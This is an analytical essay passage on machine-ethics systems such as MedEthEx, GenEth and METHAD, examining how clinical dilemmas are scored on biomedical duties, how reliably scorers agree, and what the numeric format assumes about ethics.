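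| 0 | This action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will probably improve it | Not used |
| -1 | This action will probably cause some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | Try again to change the patient's mind |
| -2 | This action will probably cause severe preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it a lot | Not used |

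The autonomy column has gaps because the dilemma always involves autonomy but never goes as far as forcing treatment on anyone.

These definitions mention only the patient and no longer include duration or the number of people affected. If the man who refuses an antibiotic has a contagious infection, the levels assigned to his case don't reflect the danger to his family.

Probability appears only as the word "likely" in the original wording. Jeremy, the Andersons' utilitarian program, had a separate rating for it (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). MedEthEx has no such rating, so its definitions leave unclear how to score a small chance of something terrible. Suppose a patient who has heard false rumours about a drug refuses it, although it would lower his risk of a fatal stroke from 5% to 2%. Refusing probably won't harm him, so a scorer who reads "likely" literally enters 0 for both nonmaleficence and beneficence,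 and the learned principle favours accepting the refusal. A scorer who counts a small risk of death as some harm enters -1 for accepting and +1 for trying again to persuade him, and the principle then favours trying again.

The definitions are also unclear about what a second conversation achieves. Trying again can prevent a death only if the patient changes his mind. In the antibiotic case it scores +2, meaning that it will probably prevent severe harm, even though a man with long-standing religious objections will probably refuse again. That score makes sense only if the scorer assumes that the attempt succeeds. Without that assumption, trying again would score 0 for any patient who is unlikely to be persuaded. If such a patient's refusal were less than fully autonomous, the advice would then change from trying again to accepting the refusal, and the worker could give up sooner on patients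 who held more stubbornly to a mistake.

### Counting the same death as harm and as lost benefit

Accepting a patient's refusal of facial surgery scores -2 on beneficence, even though it leaves him as he was, because the surgery could have greatly improved his life. One judgment about how much the surgery could help therefore determines the scores of both actions.

Harm and benefit can also overlap. In the chemotherapy case, Anderson and colleagues count the loss of the same few months twice, as some harm because the patient dies sooner and as a violation of beneficence because the patient misses a somewhat longer life. The antibiotic patient's death likewise seems to account for a score of -2 on both duties. In the facial growth case, by contrast, years of rejection and a damaged career count only as a lack of benefit, and both actions score 0 on nonmaleficence.

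These choices affect the rule. Keeping the same four patients and the same four verdicts, one can change how a single case is scored and repeat the search by hand:

| Change to one case | Result |
|---|---|
| Chemotherapy: count the earlier death only as harm | The same four clauses |
| Chemotherapy: count it only as lost benefit, at level 1 | No possible rule, because the case becomes identical to the swapped virus case |
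| Chemotherapy: count it only as lost benefit, at level 2 | A rule that never mentions nonmaleficence |
| Facial growth: count the patient's isolation as some harm too | A rule that never mentions beneficence |

So the system can learn from the same verdicts either that only harm justifies another attempt at persuasion or that only a large benefit does. Anderson and colleagues found support for Ross's ranking of nonmaleficence above beneficence, but that support depends on their classifying the cancer patient's death under harm and the other man's isolation under benefit.

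Scoring them this way is reasonable if harm means becoming worse off than one is now and benefit means becoming better off. The cancer patient will get worse without treatment, while the man with the growth will stay as he is. The virus patient already has his symptoms, so relieving them is a benefit. On these definitions, the cancer patient's earlier death should count only as harm, but as the first row shows, the double counting makes no difference to the rule. However, the published definitions do not mention the patient's current condition as a baseline, and someone scoring a new patient could easily use another.

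### Two refusals of the same antibiotic

The developers of MedEthEx contrast the religious patient with another man, who refuses the same life-saving antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medication. Both will probably die without the drug, and it would help both equally. In the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, their levels are:

| Reason for refusing | Accept | Try again | Preferable action |
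|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear | (-2, -2, +1) | (+2, +2, -1) | Try again |
| Long-standing religious belief | (-2, -2, +2) | (+2, +2, -1) | Accept |

The two cases differ in one number. For the religious patient, accepting scores 3 higher on autonomy than another attempt, which satisfies the first clause of the learned principle. For the frightened patient, it scores only 2 higher, so no clause supports accepting, and the clause learned from the chemotherapy case supports another attempt.

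Trying again always scores -1 on autonomy, so accepting can be ahead by 3 only if it scores +2, which requires the worker to believe the refusal is fully autonomous. The clause therefore amounts to a rule that the worker should respect fully autonomous refusals, and the program has not discovered how much autonomy it takes to outweigh a death. Few people would dispute this rule. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) notes that patients with full decisional capacity already have a legal right to refuse treatment. People might dispute whether a religious conviction leaves a refusal fully autonomous while a fear does not, and the scorer has to settle this before the principle applies.

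The definition also refers to what the worker believes about the patient. Two workers who disagree about the same man can both follow it correctly, enter different values (+1 and +2), and get opposite advice about whether to let him refuse a life-saving drug.

Wrongly entering +2 is the more serious mistake, because it may let a frightened patient die, while wrongly entering +1 leads to an unwelcome conversation with a patient whose mind is made up. This is a reason to enter +1 when in doubt, but a worker who always did so would keep challenging patients whose convictions are merely unfamiliar. The published definitions give no instruction for doubtful cases.

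### What makes a refusal fully autonomous

Anderson and colleagues took their three criteria from a biomedical ethics textbook: sufficient understanding, sufficient freedom from external constraints, and sufficient freedom from internal constraints. They count the effects of medication and "irrational fears or values that will likely change over time" among the internal constraints.

The criteria do guide the scorer. The virus patient believes a false rumour, the cancer patient denies his diagnosis, and the man with the growth is probably depressed, so each refusal falls short of them for a reason the scorer can state and check. The religious patient understands that he will probably die, and his belief is long-standing, which suggests that it won't change.

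Now suppose the patient converted three months ago. He understands the consequences, nobody is pressing him, and he holds his new belief firmly. The scorer still has to predict whether his values will change, since some converts leave within a year and others stay for life. If the worker accepts the refusal and the patient dies, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. It is also debatable whether the prediction should matter. People make many binding decisions based on values they later give up, and a doctor who waits for a patient's values to prove stable may be refusing to take the convert seriously.

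A long-held secular conviction is also hard to score, because it could be a value or a mistaken belief. Suppose a man refuses the antibiotic because he has thought for thirty years that the body should heal itself without drugs. His conviction is at least as stable as the religious patient's. If the scorer regards it as a value, accepting his refusal scores +2. If the scorer regards it as a mistaken belief about how infections heal, the man lacks sufficient understanding, much like the virus patient, and accepting his refusal scores +1. The scorer could ask the same question about the religious patient, who may expect God to cure him. The criteria allow the scorer to treat religious convictions more gently than secular ones but don't require it.

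The wording of the last criterion also leaves room for disagreement. "Irrational" may describe only the fears or also the values, and "likely change over time" may describe only the values or also the fears. If "likely change over time" applies to fears, a lifelong terror of needles would not count as an internal constraint, because it is unlikely to change. The developers presumably did not intend this, since they treat irrational fear as a clear example of a constraint.

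A different standard would change which patients count as competent. Meier and colleagues cite a widely accepted account of decisional capacity, which requires patients to be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate the medical consequences and reason about the options. It doesn't require stable values, so the recent convert easily qualifies. The cancer patient, whom MedEthEx treats as competent, may well not qualify, because he doesn't appreciate that he is ill. He would then fall outside the dilemma MedEthEx was designed for. Either standard is defensible, and any hospital has to set one, but a score of +1 or +2 doesn't show which standard the scorer used.

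### Whether scorers agree

All this would matter less if trained people assigned the same levels to the same case. There is some evidence on whether they do, but it comes from studies of somewhat different questions.

Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested whether people have measurable general preferences among the biomedical principles and whether those preferences predict their judgments. The participants were 94 first-year psychology students in Australia. Page treated confidentiality and truth-telling as separate principles, which made six. For each of the 15 possible pairs, the students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they preferred one principle to the other. A standard method, the analytic hierarchy process, turned each student's ratings into six weights that add up to 1.

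On average, nonmaleficence received a weight of 0.25 and the others between 0.12 and 0.16. But the students' answers were not very consistent. The method measures inconsistency with a ratio that is 0 for perfectly consistent comparisons and 1 for random ones. Someone who prefers autonomy to justice, justice to beneficence, and beneficence to autonomy would raise this ratio. The method's inventor recommends a limit of 0.10, and the students averaged 0.32. Removing the most inconsistent students left the average weights unchanged. Page suggests that people may have compared the principles along more than one dimension.

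The results also depended on how the students were asked. When they ranked the principles, 50% put justice in the top two and 22% put autonomy there, but the two principles had the same average weight in the paired comparisons.

The students also judged four medical scenarios, including one about a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses. None of the 24 correlations between the six weights and the four judgments was significant, and the largest was only 0.17 in absolute value. Page concludes that people say they value the principles but do not seem to use them directly when making decisions.

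This is less damaging to MedEthEx than it may seem, because Page measured how important people think a principle is in general, whereas a level measures how far one action satisfies or violates that principle in one case. One of Page's explanations is that the details of a case change how much each principle matters, which is also why the Andersons learn from cases instead of asking ethicists for general weights. The inconsistency is more worrying, although the participants were students answering a one-hour questionnaire, not ethicists.

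Newer evidence bears more directly on how cases are scored. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built a set of 50 clinical dilemmas to infer which principles people and language models put first from the choices they make. Each dilemma has two options, and each option is tagged as promoting (+1), violating (-1) or neutral towards (0) each of the four biomedical principles. The researchers then subtract one option's numbers from the other's, as MedEthEx does.

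To check the tags, eight physicians scored the cases again without seeing the original tags or each other's. Most cases had two scorers, and the rest had three. On average, pairs of physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.527. The physicians matched the original tags 70% of the time.

Some conditions favoured agreement. All eight physicians had helped to build or approve the set of cases. Reviewers had earlier rejected 60 of 110 candidates, some because the conflict did not fit the four principles clearly. A scale of three tags also leaves less room for disagreement than MedEthEx's five levels. But the researchers chose hard cases in which neither option was clearly better, and routine cases may be easier to score.

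Most of the disagreements (83%) were about whether an option affected a principle at all. Only 17% were between "promotes" and "violates", or about one in fourteen of all comparisons. MedEthEx's learned principle is sensitive to the more common kind, because *any* harm can tip it towards another attempt. Suppose one scorer thinks the virus patient's untreated symptoms are only a missed benefit, while another also counts them as some harm. The second scorer's levels are the same as those of the chemotherapy case, so the advice changes from accepting the refusal to trying again.

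Chandak and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the tags by replacing the original tags with the physicians' new ones while keeping every choice the same. The top-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the twelve language models, and the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two. The comparison between models changed less, and those whose priorities were closest to the physicians' mostly stayed closest. The study's method fits weights instead of clauses, so its figures do not apply to MedEthEx, but they show that moderate disagreement in scoring can change which principle appears to matter most.

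### METHAD

METHAD, which Meier and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Munich, is the most ambitious attempt to turn clinical cases into numbers for these principles. It is an advisory program for hospitals that uses the same three duties as MedEthEx. It covers many dilemmas, including abortion, consent in minors and the withdrawal of treatment, while MedEthEx handles only one.

METHAD's users enter 20 facts and estimates about a case instead of scoring the principles directly. The developers chose these inputs by identifying what usually matters in clinical ethics committees' discussions. They wanted few enough questions to keep the tool usable, but enough to capture what is special about a patient. The questions separate much of what MedEthEx combines into one level. A user enters the expected gains in life expectancy and quality of life, and the likelihood of each. The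 patient can use a slider to indicate a preference between a longer life and a better one. Capacity to decide has four grades, and further questions cover the patient's age, any advance directive and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

A network called a fuzzy cognitive map then combines these values. People assign each node a meaning, such as "autonomy". Each node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, each multiplied by a weight, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and passes the result on. This repeats until the values settle, and a final node gives a recommendation between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). The program learns the weights by starting with random guesses and repeatedly combining the best of them. METHAD therefore learns how probability, size and duration combine into a value for a principle, which is part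 of a scorer's job in MedEthEx.

Nonmaleficence also means different things in METHAD and MedEthEx, although in both it comes from Beauchamp and Childress. In METHAD, it covers damage the treatment might do, such as side effects. A death that the treatment would prevent counts under beneficence, as a gain in life expectancy, which avoids counting the death twice. In MedEthEx, accepting a patient's refusal of an antibiotic severely violates nonmaleficence because the patient will die. A clause about "any harm" would therefore have a very different effect in METHAD.

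The training data came from 69 cases in published collections. The developers read each case, set its 20 values, and labeled it with the recommendation METHAD should learn to give. The source often suggested a solution. Where it didn't, the institute's ethics team specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. The developers also made extra versions of the cases by changing one value at a time.

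METHAD agreed with the labels in 92% of the cases it was trained on and 75% of those it had not seen, averaged over repeated splits of the data. This is a respectable result for a system with so few examples, but it measures only the step from the 20 values to a recommendation, not whether two clinicians would enter the same values for a patient. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that some values are open to interpretation. Quality of life is the clearest example, as they report that outsiders often underestimate how good disabled people find their own lives. A clinician who makes this mistake will enter too low a value, and the learned weights cannot correct it.

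METHAD had particular trouble with competent patients who refuse highly beneficial treatment, a kind of case that MedEthEx covers with a separate clause. Its recommendations for treating these patients against their will were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels. The developers explain that many training cases paired a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, so the program had difficulty learning that autonomy can override these benefits. They report that adding more versions of cases in which autonomy is decisive reduced the problem.

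The *METHAD* project page (Meier, Hein and colleagues) lists 26 responses. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that several of the inputs are subjective, so the recommendation will vary with the person who enters them. They also think METHAD leans towards treatment, because two of its three principles concern outcomes, it omits fairness, and its output has no neutral midpoint. A score of exactly 0.5 counts as approval. The trouble with competent refusals is consistent with such a bias, although the developers blame the mix of training cases. The objection about the midpoint is weaker, because few scores will be exactly 0.5. METHAD also shows users the score, so they can easily recognise a borderline case.

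Coin and Dubljević prefer a model that scores the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, also from -2 to +2. When information about the agent is missing, they enter 0, which in MedEthEx would mean that the duty is not involved. They argue that researchers must first establish that people across cultures agree on these component scores, and that machines should begin with cases in which all three scores have the same sign. The first requirement is sensible for any system of this kind, but the second would exclude most of the cases on which anyone would want advice.

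In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) object to METHAD's omission of justice. Meier and colleagues had left it out because countries distribute health care according to conflicting theories, and choosing one would have built a political assumption into the program. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reply that social and economic conditions are closely connected to the other factors in a decision. This is plausible even for METHAD's most factual inputs, which can still reflect unfairness when justice is left out. For example, how long a patient will live after an operation depends partly on aftercare, so a patient with poor access to care may get a lower value for life expectancy and a weaker recommendation to treat.

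The developers answered some of their critics in a short paper in *Clinical Ethics* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022). According to its abstract on PhilArchive, the criticisms concern either how they built METHAD or whether hospitals should use such systems at all. In the original article they had already accepted that METHAD would need hundreds more cases and ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future. On the project page they suggest using it to train medical students. Disagreement about the inputs could be useful there, since two students who enter different values for the same patient would have to explain their choices to each other.

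## What the number format assumes about ethics

Turning cases into numbers would commit a system to some moral claims even if every scorer entered the same levels. Anderson and Anderson present GenEth as assuming little, since it starts without any particular features, duties or levels and gets them all from an ethicist. But they also hold that, for ethics, actions are "characterized solely by the degrees of presence or absence" of the relevant features. This premise, together with the way GenEth subtracts levels and builds clauses, commits the system to answers to several disputed questions before anyone enters a case.

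### Equal steps

The learner receives only the differentials, not the levels. The differential is 1 whether the two actions are at -1 and -2 on a duty or at +2 and +1. Making a serious violation less serious therefore counts exactly as much as improving on something already good.

Whether this makes sense depends on the kind of scale. Stevens (1946) gives the classic account in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, the numbers record only an order, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well. On an interval scale, such as Fahrenheit temperature, equal gaps between numbers stand for equal gaps in the thing measured, so one may change only the unit and the zero point. Of the two, only an interval scale allows differences between numbers to be compared. Stevens would allow calculations that treat ranks as evenly spaced, because they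 often give useful results, but he warned that averages computed this way are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Narens (1981) makes the related point that assuming a type of scale means assuming something about the thing being measured.

The levels in these systems look ordinal. An ethicist chooses between "somewhat violated" and "very violated", or between some harm and severe harm. Nobody checks whether the step from no harm to some harm is as big as the step from some harm to severe harm, and the second step is almost certainly bigger if severe harm includes death.

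This causes little trouble in MedEthEx, because the two actions have opposite scores on harm and benefit. Whenever accepting a refusal scores -2 on nonmaleficence, trying again scores +2, so a bigger differential always means more is at stake.

It matters more in the driving example. Suppose a driver is about to hit a wall at a speed that will wreck the car without hurting anyone, and the automated control could reduce the damage to a dent. On collision, leaving the driver in control scores -2 and taking control scores -1. Now suppose another driver is passing a row of parked cars at a safe distance, and the automated control would keep a slightly wider gap. Here leaving the driver in control scores +1 on collision and taking control scores +2. In both situations, taking control also overrides the driver, so it scores -1 on autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores +1. Nothing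 else differs. The differentials are therefore the same in both situations, 1 for collision and -2 for autonomy, and both are draws under the published principle.

If an ethicist thinks the car should take over before the crash but not beside the parked cars, the learner gets the same differentials with opposite verdicts, and no clause can separate the two cases. Adding more cases would not help. The ethicist would have to change the levels or add a feature.

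Subtraction removes detail by giving many pairs of duty vectors the same differentials. Three duties with five levels each give 125 possible duty vectors and so 15,625 ordered pairs. Anderson and colleagues count 729 possible combinations of differentials, about one for every 21 pairs.

### Weighted sums and the top autonomy level

Anderson and Anderson say that the 2006 work formally proved weighted sums too crude to capture how duties relate. Their claim holds for the scores they assigned. The antibiotic and chemotherapy cases rule out all nonnegative weights. Negative weights don't work either, because those two cases would then require a negative weight for autonomy, while the virus and facial growth cases require a positive one.

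Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 on autonomy, and the definition of that level doesn't determine how far it lies above +1. Changing the score to +6 would keep the autonomy levels in the same order (-1, +1, +6), but accepting a fully autonomous refusal would then be ahead of trying again by 7 on autonomy instead of 3. For other refusals, accepting would still be ahead by 2.

Give autonomy a weight of 1, nonmaleficence 1.1 and beneficence 0.6. The differentials for harm and benefit are 0, 2 or 4, depending on how much is at stake, so the weighted advantage of trying again on these two duties is:

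| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No harm at stake | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Some harm | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Severe harm | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

If the refusal is fully autonomous, trying again wins only with more than 7, which it never reaches. Otherwise it needs more than 2, and it wins in every cell except the first two of the top row. These results match the published rule in all 18 possible cases. In the antibiotic case, for example, accepting now totals 2.6 and trying again totals 2.4.

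Whether weighted sums fail therefore depends on the scale. If the label is a whole number, +6 is the lowest value that works for all 18 cases, but +4 is enough for the four training cases. With +4, any weights that fit those four verdicts favour accepting a refusal that is less than fully autonomous when some harm but no benefit is at stake, whereas the published rule favours trying again. The ethicists' four verdicts don't show which is right.

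The value +6 builds into the scale what the clauses build into the rule, namely that full autonomy is in a class of its own. So until someone justifies the spacing of the levels, we can't conclude anything about how duties relate from the failure of weighted sums.

The weights also mean little without the scale. With weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence and 0.6 for beneficence, avoiding harm appears to matter nearly twice as much as doing good. But if some harm and severe harm are labelled 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, on both the positive and the negative side, weights of 0.55 for nonmaleficence and 0.9 for beneficence reproduce the same rule.

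The clauses are less sensitive to the choice of numbers. Repeating the search by hand with +6 in place of +2 produces a rule that gives the same advice in all 18 cases, because each clause only compares differentials with thresholds and never trades one duty off against another. This stability is a better argument for clauses than the claim about expressive power.

Some critics overlook this difference. Lucas and Comstock describe EthEl, the medication-reminder program, as adding up each action's levels and choosing the action with the higher total. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will please the media and raise the share price. They argue that if ten thousand people benefit, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy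 at -10,001 to outweigh the total benefit, although -2 would be enough for a single shareholder. But a clause that sets a minimum for autonomy alone, like the first one in MedEthEx, applies no matter how many people benefit.

The objection does apply to the weighted sum with +6, which protects autonomous refusals only because harm and benefit stop at level 2. If a scorer could enter level 3 for a harm worse than severe, the advantage of trying again could reach 9, more than 7.

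Clauses have a different problem. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation, which would let a machine sort its options from best to worst. Take four imaginary actions:

| Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +2 | +2 | -1 |
| B | -2 | -2 | +2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | +2 | +2 | -2 |

B differs from A by (-4, -4, 3), as accepting differs from trying again in the antibiotic case, so B is preferable to A. C differs from B by (2, 2, -2), as trying again differs from accepting in the chemotherapy case, so C is preferable to B. D differs from C by the same amounts, so D is preferable to C. If preference were transitive, D would be preferable to A. But D is the same as A except that it respects autonomy less, and neither is preferable under MedEthEx's principle.

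Any rule that uses differentials and fits the four verdicts will prefer B to A, C to B and D to C. This problem arises because such a rule treats a drop in autonomy from +2 to 0, or from 0 to -2, as equal to a drop from +1 to -1. MedEthEx avoids the problem because it compares only two actions and doesn't use 0 or -2 for autonomy. A robot that has to sort a longer list of actions could face it.

### Duties that cannot change sides

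Clauses set only minimums, so satisfying a duty more can never count against an action. If an action does better on one duty and nothing else changes, it still meets every clause it met before, and the alternative meets no new ones. Anderson and colleagues describe a version of this as a commonsense inference: a case that does at least as well on every duty as a case already judged positive should be positive too. This is reasonable if each duty always counts in the same direction.

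The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that moral reasons work this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he attributes to Ross the view, which he calls atomism, that a consideration that is a reason in one case is a reason in the same direction in every case. Dancy defends holism, the view that the same consideration can be a reason for an action in one case, a reason against it in another and no reason at all in a third. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but at the wrong moment it can be a reason to keep quiet. Holism is the main argument for moral particularism, the family of views that deny or play down the role of principles in morality.

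Pleasure is an even clearer example, because a sadist's pleasure in hurting someone seems to make the act worse. Suppose an ethicist enters two cases, scored on the duties to increase pleasure and to avoid harm. In the first, showing a film (2, 0) gives people pleasure and harms nobody, while cancelling it (0, 0) does neither. The ethicist prefers showing the film, so the differential is (2, 0). In the second, two people would inflict the same injury, one with enjoyment (2, -2) and the other without (0, -2). The ethicist thinks the joyless act is less bad, so the differential is (-2, 0). But reversing the film case gives the same differential as a negative example, so no rule can fit both verdicts.

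Atomists have a reply. The encyclopedia reports that several of them treat such exceptions as parts of a larger reason, so that what counts in favour of an action is, for instance, non-malicious pleasure. In GenEth, an ethicist could narrow the feature in this way. The sadist's enjoyment would then score 0, and the two cruel acts would tie. To make the enjoyment count against the act, the ethicist has to add a separate duty to avoid taking pleasure in another's suffering. If the sadistic act scores -2 on the new duty and everything else scores 0, two clauses fit both cases:

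1. avoiding sadistic pleasure at least 1;
2. pleasure at least -1, and avoiding sadistic pleasure at least -1.

The ethicist now gets both verdicts, and pleasure still never counts against anything. But the rule doesn't show that the two duties concern the same enjoyment, or why that enjoyment is bad in one case and good in the other. A scorer must also decide whether laughing at a clumsy friend is sadistic, and the rule uses whatever number the scorer enters.

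Each exception handled this way adds a feature. The encyclopedia mentions a worry that reasons made up of many facts will seldom recur across cases. This is a practical problem for a learning system, because a feature that appears in only one training case can account for the verdict in that case but gives little guidance about others.

The Andersons need only the considerations on their lists to keep the same direction in every case. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a weak particularism on which some considerations change direction and others never do. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. Preventing harm and respecting autonomy plausibly never change direction either. The eldercare robot's duty to minimise non-interaction is a weaker candidate,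 because talking to a patient who is asleep, or who has asked to be left alone, does her no good. A scorer could enter 0 or a negative level in those situations, and the robot might then behave well, but the exception would be in the scoring and not in the principle.

Clauses can express some of what holists mean. In MedEthEx, a large benefit decides the case if the refusal is less than fully autonomous, but makes no difference otherwise. A duty's influence can therefore depend on the other duties, although they can't change whether it counts for or against an action. Critics of particularism also point out that reasons might vary with context in regular ways that a principle could describe. The encyclopedia's example is Kant, who arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when promoting it is consistent with the moral law. A rule made of minimums can include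 a condition like that.

Some particularists deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to a verdict. If they are right, the formula GenEth searches for doesn't exist. The philosopher Selim Berker replies that it's hard to make sense of a reason "counting in favour" of an action without such a formula. His argument supports looking for one, but it doesn't show that a few minimums on a few duties are enough.

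### Same numbers, same verdict

If two cases have the same duty vectors, the system must give them the same verdict, however much they differ in other ways. Anderson and Anderson state this themselves, and GenEth uses it to detect contradictions between judged cases.

Clauses can fit a set of judged cases if and only if no negative example does at least as well on every duty as some positive example. Any clause that covers a positive example also covers a negative example that does at least as well on every duty. When there is no such negative example, the cases can be fitted with one clause for each positive example, using that example's differentials as the clause's minimums. The conflicts over the parked cars and the sadist both violate the condition.

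Most moral philosophers accept a weaker requirement called supervenience, which says that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Any non-moral difference is enough, including one that nobody has thought of. GenEth requires a difference in the listed features that is large enough to change a level and that remains after subtraction.

Anderson and Anderson defend the format as an attempt to reach the "distilled core" of ethical decision making. The computer scientist J. R. Quinlan had raised two objections to describing things by lists of attributes. The first is that the attributes are fixed in advance, to which Anderson and Anderson reply that GenEth adds features and widens ranges when the cases require it. The second is that rules can mention only those attributes. They reply that ethical principles do seem expressible this way, without higher-order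 relations between features.

Their first answer is fair, but the list of features is still fixed at any given moment and can be badly incomplete. After the first two driving cases, GenEth had a working principle based on collisions, lanes and the driver's autonomy, but no feature for harm to people.

The second answer is less convincing. A surgeon might remove an unconscious patient's kidney because it is diseased and would have killed him, or because it is healthy and will save a stranger. Either way, the patient loses a kidney and a life is saved, so a scorer could reasonably enter the same levels for harm and benefit. The important difference is whether the person harmed is also the person who benefits, which is a relation between the two features. Predicate logic could state this directly because it can name individuals and the relations between them. In GenEth, an ethicist would have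 to turn the relation into another number, perhaps by adding a duty not to use one person for the sake of another. An ethicist can always do this, so in a sense Anderson and Anderson are right that features are enough, but someone has to notice the relation and judge it before the learner can use it.

Their case for leaving details out is stronger. A complete list of factual situations with a verdict for each would satisfy supervenience, but philosophers on both sides of the particularism debate agree that it would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant details and explain nothing. Leaving details out also helps treat people equally. MedEthEx gives the same advice for two patients with the same levels, whatever their income or accent, although those things can still affect the advice if a scorer lets them influence the levels.

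Anderson and Anderson also exclude time and probability from the distillation. They call these "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature without being features themselves, and leave them to the part of the system that finds each feature's current value. The learned rule therefore can't distinguish a small chance of a terrible harm from the certainty of a mild one if both are scored -1, although an ethicist might accept one and not the other. They do suggest that probability might enter the principle as a degree of certainty for each clause, based on how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the cases behind it.

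## How GenEth detects a faulty description of cases, and what it misses

Unlike MedEthEx, GenEth starts with no features, and it can show that its current list of features, or the scale for one of them, is inadequate. This is the Andersons' best answer to the objection that everything depends on what people decide in advance, because the encoding doesn't have to be right at the start if ethicists can correct it along the way.

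*How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) sets out the plan, which assumes only that every ethical dilemma involves at least one duty. If one duty is enough, it is absolute. Otherwise, the list of duties grows. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) explains that the Andersons leave the features open to minimise bias.

### The dialogue with the ethicist

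The Andersons call this process machine learning, and the subtitle of their book chapter *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) begins "Machine Learning of Features of Ethical Dilemmas". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) likewise describes GenEth as analysing a situation to determine its ethical features, though in practice the ethicist determines them.

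The Andersons' chapter in *Machine Medical Ethics*, edited by van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015), presents an imagined dialogue of this kind about a system that reminds patients to take their medication. The program prompts the ethicist for a dilemma, the possible actions, the preferable one, and a feature that one action has and the other lacks. Suppose the ethicist answers that the system should notify an overseer when a patient refuses a drug, because she will otherwise be harmed. The program infers a duty to minimise harm. It then prompts for a case in which the system should not notify anyone. The ethicist might describe a patient who skips a dose that matters little. The program then prompts the ethicist to say whether this case involves a second feature or only a different degree of the first.

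Asking for the opposite verdict is a good idea because it actively looks for problems. If notifying the overseer would still prevent a little harm in the second case, a finer scale for harm can't explain the verdict, because when preventing harm is the only duty, no consistent rule can prefer the action that prevents less of it. The program can then detect that a duty is missing, but the ethicist has to name it, for example respect for the patient's autonomy.

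The program infers whether each duty is to maximise or minimise a feature. According to Anderson and Anderson, the duty is to maximise a feature if it is present in the preferable action or absent from the other one, and to minimise it in the reverse situation. This works in a case with one feature but can fail when duties conflict. In the driving example's hospital case, the car should leave the driver in control even though the driver is speeding. Staying within the speed limit is therefore absent from the preferable action, and the rule, applied literally, yields a duty to minimise it. The published list has a duty to maximise it, so someone presumably corrected the direction.

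If nobody had noticed the mistake, it would have shown up two cases later, when the ethicist wanted the car to stop a driver who was going far over the speed limit. Taking control would then have scored worse on both autonomy and the reversed speed duty, and better on no other duty. No clause can favour such an action without also favouring the opposite one.

### From contradictions to repairs

GenEth reports a contradiction when an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with the same duty vectors. Anderson and Anderson reason that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way that the vectors don't represent. The difference may be one of kind, which requires a new feature and a new duty, or one of degree, which requires a wider range of levels on an existing duty.

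A contradiction shows that the encoding is faulty only if both verdicts are correct. The ethicist may instead have misjudged one of the cases, and under Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, could reasonably change that verdict rather than the encoding. The program cannot determine which change is right.

Finding contradictions is still useful, since people easily forget how they judged earlier cases. In the 2015 chapter, the Andersons expect the program to force ethicists to sharpen their distinctions between dilemmas that look alike. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the couple, Susan Leigh Anderson says the field has a second purpose after making machines behave well, which is to make ethics clearer. An ethicist could benefit from the exercise even if nobody put the resulting principle into a robot.

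### Two repairs for the antibiotic refusals

The two men who refuse a life-saving antibiotic, one out of religious belief and the other out of irrational fear, show why the choice of repair matters. In MedEthEx, their cases differ only in the autonomy level for accepting the refusal (+2 or +1). If the scale had stopped at +1, the two cases would have had identical vectors but opposite verdicts, and GenEth would have reported a contradiction.

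This shorter scale would also have made MedEthEx's four training cases impossible to fit. Accepting the cancer patient's refusal would respect autonomy as much as accepting the religious patient's, with less harm and less lost benefit, yet the ethicists favour accepting only the religious patient's refusal. A check for identical vectors would miss this conflict because the vectors differ. The conflict would still appear during learning, since any clause that covered the right answer for the religious patient would also cover the wrong answer for the cancer patient.

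An ethicist could repair the contradiction by adding a value of +2 to the autonomy scale for fully autonomous refusals, as in the published version. The ethicist could instead leave the scale alone and add a duty to respect religious conviction. On this duty, accepting the religious man's refusal would score +1 and trying again would score -1, while both actions would score 0 for the frightened man.

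Either repair lets the learner fit all five training cases, including the two antibiotic cases. Repeating the search by hand with the new duty produces a clause that favours accepting any refusal based on religious conviction, whatever the harm. The search also adds a condition that the clauses for trying again must not override such a conviction.

Two more patients will probably die without the antibiotic. One is a ninety-year-old man with no religious beliefs. He understands the consequences, nobody is pressuring him, and he has said for years that he wants no more treatment. The other is a believer whose religion forbids the drug, but he has misunderstood his doctor and thinks his infection is mild.

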